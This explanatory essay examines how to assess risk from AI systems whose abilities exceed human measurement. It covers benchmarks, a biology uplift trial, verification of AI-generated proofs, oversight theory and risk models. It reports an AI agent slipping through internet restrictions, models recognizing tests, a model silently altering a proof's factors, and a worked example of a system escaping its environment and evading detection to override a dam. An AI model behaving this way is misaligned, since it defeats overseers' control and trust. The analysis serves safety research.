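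A rating based on even games wouldn't reveal how well a chess engine plays at a large disadvantage. Stockfish and Leela are both far stronger than any person in even games, but an amateur easily beat Stockfish when it had no queen, while Leela, also without a queen, held its own against masters. Leela's odds versions had special training for these unequal games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing against Leela to playing while tired and making one blunder after another. This skill matters for judging danger because a conflict between people and an AI system would probably begin on very unequal terms.

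The chess analogy could understate or overstate the danger. As titotal points out, the real world has secrets, new technology, betrayal and many more possible strategies than chess, all of which favor the more intelligent side. A chess program, for example, can't persuade its opponent's pieces to change sides. But humanity's initial advantage could be far larger than an extra queen. An AI system discovered early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity.

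A commenter replied that a superintelligent system would not reveal itself until it had secured victory. The players in these experiments always knew a game had begun. They could also lose and try again, as titotal did about 50 times before his first win with an extra rook, but humanity might get only one attempt.

### Ability, agency and access

An extra queen changes what a chess player can do without changing how well the player thinks. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction for AI. They treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions that can combine to create danger, and they reject the simple rule that a more capable AI system is more dangerous.

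Ability is what a system can do when it tries. Agency, which Sienicki and Sienicki call autonomy, is how far the system pursues a goal through many steps without human direction. Access is what it can reach, such as the internet, money, machines or people who will follow its advice.

Suppose a company runs two copies of the same system. One answers mathematicians' questions on a computer with no network connection. The other manages the company's servers day and night and can spend the company's money. Both copies would get the same score on any test of ability, but a mistake or a harmful goal could do much more damage in the second. A less able system with the second copy's access might also be more dangerous than the first copy.

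The three conditions don't all have to come from the machine. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can cause severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, because the people decide what to do and carry it out. They also say that a highly capable system won't necessarily seek power. It could have a reason to do so if more resources would help it achieve its objective, but whether it acts on that reason depends on the system and its constraints.

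Access is harder to treat as a separate condition when a system is highly able. A system that is good at hacking can get into computers that nobody meant it to use, and a persuasive system can get people to act for it. Bostrom's list includes these skills because they turn ability into access. Tests of hacking and persuasion are therefore a better guide to danger than a mathematics test of the same average difficulty, and limits on access are less reliable for systems that do well on those tests.

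### Novices in a laboratory

AI models had scored well on biology benchmarks, even beating experts on some, which raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that tested whether such scores carried over to practical work, which people had to do themselves with a model's help.

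The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and divided them at random into two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks, which formed a sequence, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

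Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent.

The models may still have helped. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25. But the success rate the forecasters predicted for the group with language models was clearly too high, since 4 successes out of 77 imply a true rate of roughly 1 to 13 percent.

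The models also seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the people who used them, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, although chance could explain the difference. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks suggested that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

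Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often couldn't recognize a wrong answer or didn't know what to ask next. The models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

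In the internet-only group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimated effect was about as large in the other group, but too uncertain to establish a relation. A reasoning score can help predict what a person will achieve because the person also has hands, eyes and the ability to learn from a failed attempt, whereas the models had none of these when they earned their benchmark scores.

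The trial used models from mid-2025, and systems have improved greatly since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier systems could do. More capable models might make fewer mistakes, give better instructions or direct automated equipment. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the danger of current systems. It is still good evidence that a benchmark score can't replace a test of what people achieve with the system.

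### Thresholds based on human actors

AI developers' capability thresholds mostly follow Bostrom's advice to look at particular tasks. A system typically reaches a threshold if it could help a particular kind of person cause a particular harmful outcome, or could do that person's job. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow this pattern, though developers revise their policies often.

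| Policy | Whom the system would help with weapons | Whose AI research work it would match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices making known biological or chemical threats; at the higher level, experts developing a new one | A mid-career engineer assisting each researcher; at the higher level, the whole research process |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with a basic technical background; at the higher level, moderately resourced state programs | An entry-level remote researcher |
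| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any Google team working on improving AI |

These thresholds use people in two ways. In the weapons column, the system assists a person, and the danger comes from how much better that person does with the system than without it, a difference developers call "uplift". In the research column, the person is a standard for the system to match. "Expert-level virology", from the list in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also uses a person as the standard to match.

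Comparing AI systems with human actors makes sense while the systems are weaker than the best people. Far more people have basic technical training than work in state weapons programs, so a system that helps novices creates many more potential attackers. Governments and developers also know something about what novices, experts and state programs can do without AI.

However, uplift is a poor measure for the strongest actors because of a ceiling effect. If a state laboratory already succeeds 80 percent of the time, no AI system can raise its success rate by more than 20 percentage points. For the internet-only novices in the trial, who succeeded 6.6 percent of the time, the maximum is 93.4 points. A far more able system might still help the state laboratory work faster or build something more harmful, but the success rate wouldn't show either improvement.

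Ranking actors by expertise also loses its meaning once a system can do all of the intellectual work itself. A novice who follows its instructions then has the same expertise available as a state program. They still differ in their access to materials, equipment and money, but the system might help with that too. A threshold based on whether the system helps novices or experts therefore no longer distinguishes much between levels of AI ability.

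A system that has surpassed every human actor on such a list is like a test-taker with a perfect score. If one system barely surpassed the best state program and another far surpassed it, both would cross the same highest threshold.

Whether this matters depends on what a developer does when a system crosses the threshold. A developer that stopped work at the highest threshold would not need to know how far the system had gone beyond it, but one that continued with stronger safeguards would, because security that can withstand a system slightly better than human hackers may fail against one that is much better.

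Bostrom compares a system with the whole world, which would extend the list beyond individual actors and state programs. Nobody could run such a test directly, because the world's experts would all have to compete together against the system. The standard would also rise as other people gained better AI tools, so a system could lose a superpower without becoming less able.

Another option is to measure what a system causes to happen. In 2025, one version of OpenAI's higher threshold for AI research did this. A system would cross it by producing a generation of improvement in AI models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. A rate of progress has a true zero and no maximum set by human ability, so the same scale could record a fiftyfold acceleration as easily as a fivefold one. But OpenAI required the acceleration to last for several months and described it as a lagging indicator. By the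 time a developer could confirm that a system had crossed the threshold, the system would already have helped build its successors.

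## Can people still judge a system whose work they cannot follow?

Anyone testing an AI system must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. SepaRank tried to do without a judge, which meant that those posing the questions could gain by lying. When a system is far more able than any person, its examiners may become unable to judge its answers long before the questions become too hard for it. How soon that happens depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one.

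### Checking and solving

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. The simplest way to find them is to divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, until the 23rd division gives 83 × 97. Someone who has both numbers needs only one multiplication to confirm that their product is 8,051.

Factoring a number quickly becomes harder than multiplying its factors as the number grows. Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could do by hand in a few weeks. Recovering the primes by trial division would take about 10^297 attempts. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but much internet encryption has long relied on even the best being far too slow. An examiner can therefore check a system's factors by multiplying them, without knowing them beforehand or understanding how the system found them.

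Many other puzzles have answers that seem much easier to check than to find. In one, the solver must find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible combinations, but checking one means reading through the formula once. Nobody has proved that finding such values must be much harder than checking them, and whether it must be is known as the P versus NP question. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves one standard version of the puzzle faster than most experts had thought possible. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the new running time could still be enormous, and the result leaves the P versus NP question open.

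An answer is easy to check only when the system can give short evidence for it. For example, a system can show that a formula has a solution by giving the values that solve it. But when the answer is that no solution exists, there may be no short evidence, and the examiner must either trust the system or search for a solution.

A claim that a strategy will succeed is hard to check for much the same reason, because it covers everything an opponent might do. If a chess opponent has 30 possible replies at each of five turns, the game can go about 24 million ways. A weaker player can still check the claim by playing the game out, many times if necessary, but a government can't check a plan for a war or a trade dispute this way.

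The results of policy advice come late, and nobody sees what would have happened under different advice. Suppose an AI system advises a central bank on interest rates and is right 60 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The bank would need about 190 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this record from luck. At eight decisions a year, that would take about 24 years, even if everybody agreed afterwards on which decisions were right.

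Long research arguments are difficult because one bad step can ruin them. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, an argument of 1,000 steps has about a 37 percent chance of being entirely sound, and one of 10,000 steps has almost none. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their current research as a challenge for AI, under the name First Proof. OpenAI tried all ten and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts eventually judged about five of the solutions correct. One attempt had looked likely to be right until specialists criticized it.

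### Errors in the answer key

Examiners already make many mistakes near the frontier of AI ability. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A June 12 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems and left 338 in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If a third of a test's recorded answers are wrong, a flawless mathematician will score about 67 percent.

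Automatic marking has similar faults. In SWE-bench Verified, AI systems repair real software, and tests then check whether the repairs work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because AI models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require a function name that the task never mentions. These roughly 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the full set, so a faultless programmer could score as low as 84 percent. OpenAI also estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken.

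OpenAI's choice of problems makes the 59.4 percent higher than a random sample would have given. But the figure also reflects the fact that, on every benchmark, faulty questions account for a larger share of failures as systems improve. Suppose 5 percent of a test's questions have wrong answers in the key. A system that solves half of the sound questions fails 47.5 percent of the test through its own mistakes, so faulty questions account for about a tenth of its failures. If a system solves 98 percent of the sound questions, its own mistakes cover only 1.9 percent of the test, and faulty questions account for nearly three-quarters of its failures. The ranking of the best systems can then depend on which of them happen to give the same wrong answers as the key.

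Examiners might keep up by using AI to find mistakes, as Epoch did, though Epoch still promised a thorough human review of what the AI had flagged. People could do that review because they could understand an error once it was pointed out. They might not be able to do so for much harder problems.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid some of this trouble by letting a computer check the proof. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to understand only the theorem and the definitions behind it, however long the proof is, which makes checking a research argument more like checking a factorization.

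In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof concerns fluids under an outside force, and Liu points out that the famous prize problem is about fluids without one. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians still trying to follow the argument at the end of October.

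The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem is the one its author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right to a mathematician may mean something else. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Bastounis et al., 2026) proposes an audit for such mismatches. The worst of the audit's five verdicts is that the statement has changed, because a reader would mistake the proof for an answer to the original question.

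Such mismatches are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 published theorems that were translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. AI models later audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. For seven other theorems, the audit showed that the published version lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections of this kind, or about one for every seven statements.

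A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. Lean accepted the result, but the written proof was still wrong.

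Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. One written estimate uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. A reader who has checked the formal statement can therefore rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but the code doesn't guarantee that the paper correctly explains why.

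Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, including the most ambiguous, so it gives little indication of how hard a particular paper is to translate.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 results, from an internal model that it had given about 4,000 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 42 percent of the results, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned in its notes that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

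Checking these manuscripts by hand would take far longer than solving the problems did. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. For 372 results, that comes to about 1,100 hours, not counting the problems the model failed to solve. A referee who spent one 40-hour week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need nearly 29,000 hours, or more than 14 working years.

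The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It said it had found the problems in an internal audit, and that it had published about half of the results without full verification.

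Outside checks have covered only a small part of the collection. Liu's group built a program, OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the group examined. Eleven preprints are too few to conclude much about the rest, and the group was demonstrating its own tool. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

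People have looked harder at ten results that OpenAI released in August, all with Lean proofs. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments from their own project and found no confirmed error in a main result that had survived scrutiny, but they don't treat this as full verification. One reviewer thought key passages in one proof were too compressed to check.

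In another case, the reviewers wrongly reported an error in a formula because their software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. A mathematician later provided better evidence by proving a stronger version of one of the ten theorems. If the definitions match, OpenAI's theorem follows from the stronger one, so people can accept it without relying on OpenAI's argument.

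Some later claims are even harder for outsiders to judge. On October 26, OpenAI said that its model had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided whether they found it convincing. SMARTmania reports that three computer scientists who agreed to examine another of that day's results stressed that taking part did not mean they were certifying it.

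On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Liu, Alpöge released a short explanatory note and a Lean proof reportedly 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true even if nobody understands why.

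People can't use a proof checker such as Lean to judge strategy or policy. Nobody can write "this tax will leave people better off" as a theorem, because people disagree about what "better off" means and no set of axioms describes how an economy will respond.

### Hidden reasoning and reasoning beyond us

When no proof is possible, people usually judge a decision-maker by asking for reasons and watching results. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that both methods assume that those who hold authority and those who must judge them have roughly similar minds. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability, and says nobody has needed to state it. To see what happens without it, he imagines an AI system far more able than any human institution. The system governs one limited area, such as treaty verification, and tries to do its job.

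Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not follow such a system's reasoning. It may be opaque, meaning that we lack the tools to see it, or incomprehensible, meaning that we could see all of it and still not follow it. His example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that some American judges consult about the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Its developer kept the method secret, but the underlying model was simple enough that people could have followed it if it had been disclosed. A 200-page court opinion isn't incomprehensible either, since a diligent reader can work through it. Better tools for looking inside AI systems could remove opacity but not incomprehensibility.

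Rost expects a superintelligent system's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from mental operations people can't perform. It would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in ways people can follow. This is plausible for political judgment but doesn't hold for every task. A system could find an answer by means nobody understands and then justify it in a way people can check. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and explained it to others.

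The 17-million-line proof fits neither category well. Anyone can inspect every line, and each line follows simple rules, so the proof isn't opaque. But a reader could confirm any one step and still have no idea how the proof works as a whole. Whether that counts as incomprehensible may depend on whether mathematicians can find a shorter explanation, which nobody can know in advance. Rost concedes that the classification matters. He now thinks that justifying the system's authority requires new political theory, but if the difficulty turned out to be opacity, it would be a problem for engineers.

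### Checks that fail together

Central banks are Rost's main example of people overseeing experts who know more than they do. Three checks keep a central bank accountable:

- It publishes minutes and holds press conferences, so outsiders can see what it is doing.
- Its leaders have to explain their decisions to the legislature.
- Politicians can replace those leaders.

These checks work because legislators, helped by their staff economists, can tell whether the bank is meeting its inflation target and whether its explanations make sense. Each check can also make up for a weakness in another. A bank that reveals little about its reasoning still has to answer questions, and its governor can still lose the job. Rost argues that with a far more able system all three checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system's performance.

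Suppose each of three checks misses one bad decision in five. All three would miss the same bad decision 0.8 percent of the time if they failed independently, but 20 percent of the time if they all depended on a single judgment that is wrong one time in five. The second and third checks would then add nothing.

The three checks may be less closely linked than Rost suggests. A legislature could dismiss a central bank governor whenever inflation stayed above 5 percent for two years, without understanding any of the bank's reasoning. Rost replies that an AI system's actions might change the economy so much that nobody could tell what it had caused, and that it could anticipate and shape the figures people used to judge it. AI models can also sometimes recognize that they are taking a test, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. These are serious problems for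 judging by results. Rost also worries that the system might evade dismissal, but that concerns the system's power rather than its overseers' judgment. Dismissal could therefore still work after explanations had become useless, or fail while they remained clear.

Rost applies six standards to the imagined system. Three of them depend on the overseers' judgment: whether the system's authority is legitimate, whether it is accountable, and whether people can contest its decisions. The other three, which he thinks would fail in other ways, are whether people can correct the system or shut it down, whether its authority stays within limits, and whether society could cope if it broke down.

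Checks can also fail together when everyone involved is human. Rost's example is the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when fragmented supervision, low capital requirements and a lack of system-wide oversight made one another worse. A large intelligence gap might make such failures more likely, but it isn't their only cause.

### Is the conclusion built in?

Rost anticipates the charge that his argument is circular. His standards come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and contest decisions. He applies them to a system that, by his own description, no one can understand, so the system seems bound to fail them.

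He first replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, whereas a rigged set would have failed them all. Central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy, and problems arise with emergency powers when it is time to give them up.

This shows that the standards can distinguish one human institution from another, but it doesn't answer the charge. All of those institutions have what Rost calls a bounded gap, and the charge is about radical gaps. He defines a gap as radical when it degrades the mechanisms that work under bounded gaps. The claim that a radical gap degrades those mechanisms is therefore true by definition, whatever AI systems turn out to be like.

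A real test would measure the gap in ability between the person and the system separately, then see whether the person's checks failed as the gap grew. In chess, for example, researchers could ask players rated 1100 to tell good advice from bad as the adviser's rating rose from 1500 to 3500. They could see whether explanations, second opinions and past results stopped helping at the same point. Nobody can yet do this for general ability, because no existing scale measures a very large gap.

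Rost's second reply is better. He accepts that the standards carry democratic commitments, and asks whether each failure is the fault of the imagined arrangement or of the theory. On this reading, he has shown that several safeguards that look separate will fail together if overseers can't evaluate a system independently. The warning is useful, but he doesn't establish how large a gap between overseers and system would cause this failure, or whether any AI system will reach it.

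Recent mathematics suggests that such a failure isn't inevitable. Many mathematicians could not follow the proofs that AI labs released in the autumn of 2026, but the Lean kernel could still check those that came in formal versions, because its checks don't depend on a reader's ability. People still had to judge whether the formal statements were the right ones. In policy, an expert panel, a legislative hearing and an annual review would not be independent checks on an AI system's advice if the members of all three relied on that system to explain it.

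## What would have to change in risk assessment?

Risk assessors ask how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. If an AI system were far more able than any person, they would have to answer without a reliable measure of its ability and, in many subjects, without being able to judge its work. A method that still worked under those conditions would need five things:

- A scale of ability with no human top, or an admission that nobody has one.
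- Evidence that scores keep their meaning as systems get stronger, so that a higher score still reflects more of the same ability.
- Answers that examiners can check even though they are less able than the system.
- A stated path from ability to harm, with each step open to challenge.
- A rule for what to do when nobody can put an upper limit on the system's ability.

A risk assessment can admit that it cannot measure a system's ability, instead of placing the system on a scale, because people can limit some risks without measuring ability. A bank can cap a trader's losses by limiting the money in the account, however skilled the trader is. Proposals for assessing AI risk differ in how much they rely on such limits and how much they require assessors to know about the system.

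### Causal risk models

Most tests for dangerous abilities show whether a system can do something, such as find a flaw in a program. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls such abilities sources of risk. The risk also depends on who uses the system, what they want and how well their targets are defended. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues want assessors to build causal risk models, which break the route from ability to harm into steps and give each step a probability.

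Since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear engineers have traced how smaller failures could combine to damage a reactor's core. They could list most of those failures beforehand because they knew a reactor's parts and how it would operate. Jackson and colleagues warn that nobody can make such a list for AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings.

One way to build a risk model starts from historical rates of attack and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Experts translate a system's benchmark scores into probabilities, and a computer draws many combinations of values to produce a range of likely damage. Another way uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events and conditions that lead to it. This model can include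 the defenders' precautions, and it estimates the chance that a threat will cross a stated level of harm. California law, for example, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, a standard that doesn't refer to human ability.

Causal models do well on the fourth requirement because they show the path to harm. But using them requires estimating how likely the system is to succeed at each step, and that requires a measure of its ability at that step. If two systems get perfect scores on a hacking benchmark, the experts have no basis for giving the stronger one higher probabilities of success.

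Assessors also can't easily check the experts' estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that catastrophes of the relevant kind haven't happened, so there is no record to compare with the predictions. Experiments can test single steps, and the trial of novices in a biology laboratory showed that the experts' estimates had been far too high. Asking language models for estimates could ease the shortage of experts, but Jackson and colleagues call this circular because the models are the same kind of system as the ones being assessed.

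### A worked example

Suppose an AI system in a company's laboratory could cause a flood by opening the gates of a dam. Experts who have studied human hackers estimate the chance of each step toward the flood, given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system gets out of its test environment | 0.3 |
| Nobody notices before it can act | 0.2 |
| It works out how to override the dam's safety system | 0.5 |
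| During the year, engineers connect the dam's controls, which are normally offline, to a network | 0.4 |

Multiplying these gives 0.012, or about one chance in 83.

The first three steps depend on the system's ability, but the experts' figures reflect what people can do. If nobody can put an upper limit on the system's ability, each of these three probabilities could be as high as 1. The fourth step depends on the owner's maintenance habits. With the first three probabilities at 1, the overall probability is 0.4, which is 33 times the original estimate. Suppose the owner allows connections only for emergency repairs, which happen in about one year in 20. The fourth probability then falls to 0.05, and the overall probability can't exceed that however able the system is.

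Unbounded ability also changes which precautions are worth taking. Suppose the company can afford either better detection, which cuts the second probability from 0.2 to 0.02, or the stricter rule about connecting the dam.

| Precaution | Total with the experts' figures | Total with the first three steps at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 0.4 |
| Better detection | 0.0012 | 0.4 |
| Stricter rule on connections | 0.0015 | 0.05 |

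Better detection is the slightly better choice on the experts' figures, but it achieves nothing against a system that can evade any detection. Jackson and colleagues suggest that risk models may agree on the ranking of precautions even when they disagree about the amount of damage, and that low estimates of risk may be good enough for choosing precautions. Neither suggestion holds in this example, because the two columns rank the precautions differently.

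Assessors may be unsure which column applies. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that the experts' figures are right and a 10 percent chance that the system is so able that the first three steps are certain. Without any new precautions, the risk is

0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.051

Nearly four-fifths of this probability comes from the one-in-ten chance that the experts have underestimated the system. An assessor who averaged the probability of each step separately and then multiplied the averages would get only 0.023, which is too low because a system able enough to be certain of completing one step would be certain of completing all three.

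Most current risk models mistakenly treat their probabilities as independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Estimating the link between every pair of quantities is laborious, because 5 quantities have 10 pairs and 10 quantities have 45. Adding a single variable for the system's general ability would account for much of the correlation. Assessors would still need to estimate how likely very high values of that variable are, and no existing test can provide that estimate.

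A model also covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are therefore lower bounds, but setting a safety threshold requires an upper bound. If ten separate scenarios each had a necessary step with a 5 percent probability, the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 40 percent even if the ten were independent.

### Failure-mode analysis

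Assessors can also trace a route to disaster without assigning probabilities. In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki examine what might stop each transition from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe. A harmful process has to affect the outside world, spread widely and continue despite every attempt to intervene. For it to cause extinction or permanent collapse, people's efforts to survive and rebuild also have to fail. Each transition needs its own evidence, so even a very high score on a cognitive test doesn't show that the other transitions could happen.

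In the dam example, assessors using this approach would consider what happens after the gates open. Sirens, evacuation routes and higher ground could save most of the people downstream, and none of them requires anyone to outwit the system beforehand. The four-step calculation omitted these protections because it ended with the flood.

Sienicki and Sienicki meet the first requirement by admitting that they have no scale. Their "capability–control gap" is what AI systems can do minus what people can do to understand and restrain them, but they say that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that the subtraction is only shorthand. An assessor using their method needs to know whether a particular barrier would hold against the system, but doesn't need a score for the system's general ability. The question about the barrier is narrower but can be just as hard to answer.

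Without probabilities, the method can't show whether a risk is small enough to accept, or which of two barriers a company should strengthen when it can afford only one. It is most useful for finding steps that a causal model has missed.

### Limits that do not depend on ability

The dam calculation suggests a rule for cases where nobody can bound a system's ability. Assessors would assign a probability of 1 to every step that depends on ability and allow the project only if the remaining steps keep the risk acceptably low. If the acceptable risk were 0.01, the company would have to stop, because the risk is 0.05 even under the stricter rule on connections.

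This rule requires steps that don't depend on the system's ability, and there may not be any. The figure of 0.05 depends on engineers connecting the dam only after a real emergency. A persuasive system might talk an engineer into connecting it sooner, or produce false readings that look like an emergency. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that a system with no direct access to the outside world can still influence it through people who act on its output. Rost considers constraints that a system couldn't escape however able it was, and says nobody has demonstrated one for a system far above human level.

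A recent incident at OpenAI supports the objection. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that one of the company's AI agents got through a gap in its internet restrictions in September 2026 and asked a public chatbot a question. The block on internet access depended on software with a flaw that a capable system could find, even though such a block looks like a physical limit.

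Having many targets can weaken a limit even if greater ability can't. A system with many copies could prepare to attack 14 dams at once. If each dam had an independent 5 percent chance of being connected during the year, the chance that at least one was connected would be 51 percent.

A limit can still be useful if it depends on the system's ability only to a small and known degree. The dam's owner could remove the network socket, so that an engineer who believed in a false emergency would need to order parts and spend days fitting them. Or the owner could replace the motors with hand cranks that take six people to turn, so that the system would have to deceive six people who could all see the water level. Neither change makes a flood impossible, but the assessor can estimate the remaining risk from facts about the dam and its staff instead of guessing what a superhuman hacker might do.

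This reply works better for dams than for some other targets. Persuasion and theft of money can take place entirely through computers and conversation, and an AI system with ordinary users already has access to both. If an assessor can't find a step in such a route whose probability stays low however capable the system is, the only upper limit they can justify for the route's probability is 1.

Some limits are mathematical rather than physical. Suppose a city lets an AI system choose a traffic plan, and a computer rates every possible plan from 0 to 100. If the rating is never more than 3 points from a plan's true value, the highest-rated plan can be at most 6 points worse than the best one. Sienicki and Sienicki prove this result in general form. It holds however able the system is, provided the system finds the highest-rated plan. But the 3-point limit has to apply to every plan the system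 could choose. A rating that was accurate on a thousand ordinary plans might be badly wrong about a strange one, and a more able system is more likely to find that plan. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the rating leaves out.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines evidence of different kinds into one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to apply the idea to advanced AI, takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge whether the argument succeeds.

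OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes using safety cases during training as well as before release. Under the proposal, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of ability.

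Assessing a model during training is better than waiting until it is finished, because a developer that tests only before release takes the risks of training without any assessment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before public release.

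The evidence about ability that a safety case needs depends on its argument. One argument is that the system can't cause the harm. This requires an upper limit on the system's ability, so it is the first argument to fail when tests reach their ceiling. Another is that a barrier would stop the system if it tried, which requires evidence that the barrier works against a system of that ability.

OpenAI gathers evidence of the second kind by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their restricted environments. This is a sensible test, and it needs no human reference. But if the models fail, the result applies only to models about as strong as they are. The next model in training might be stronger, and the safety case matters most if it is. Repeating the test during training would help, provided the model doesn't improve greatly between tests.

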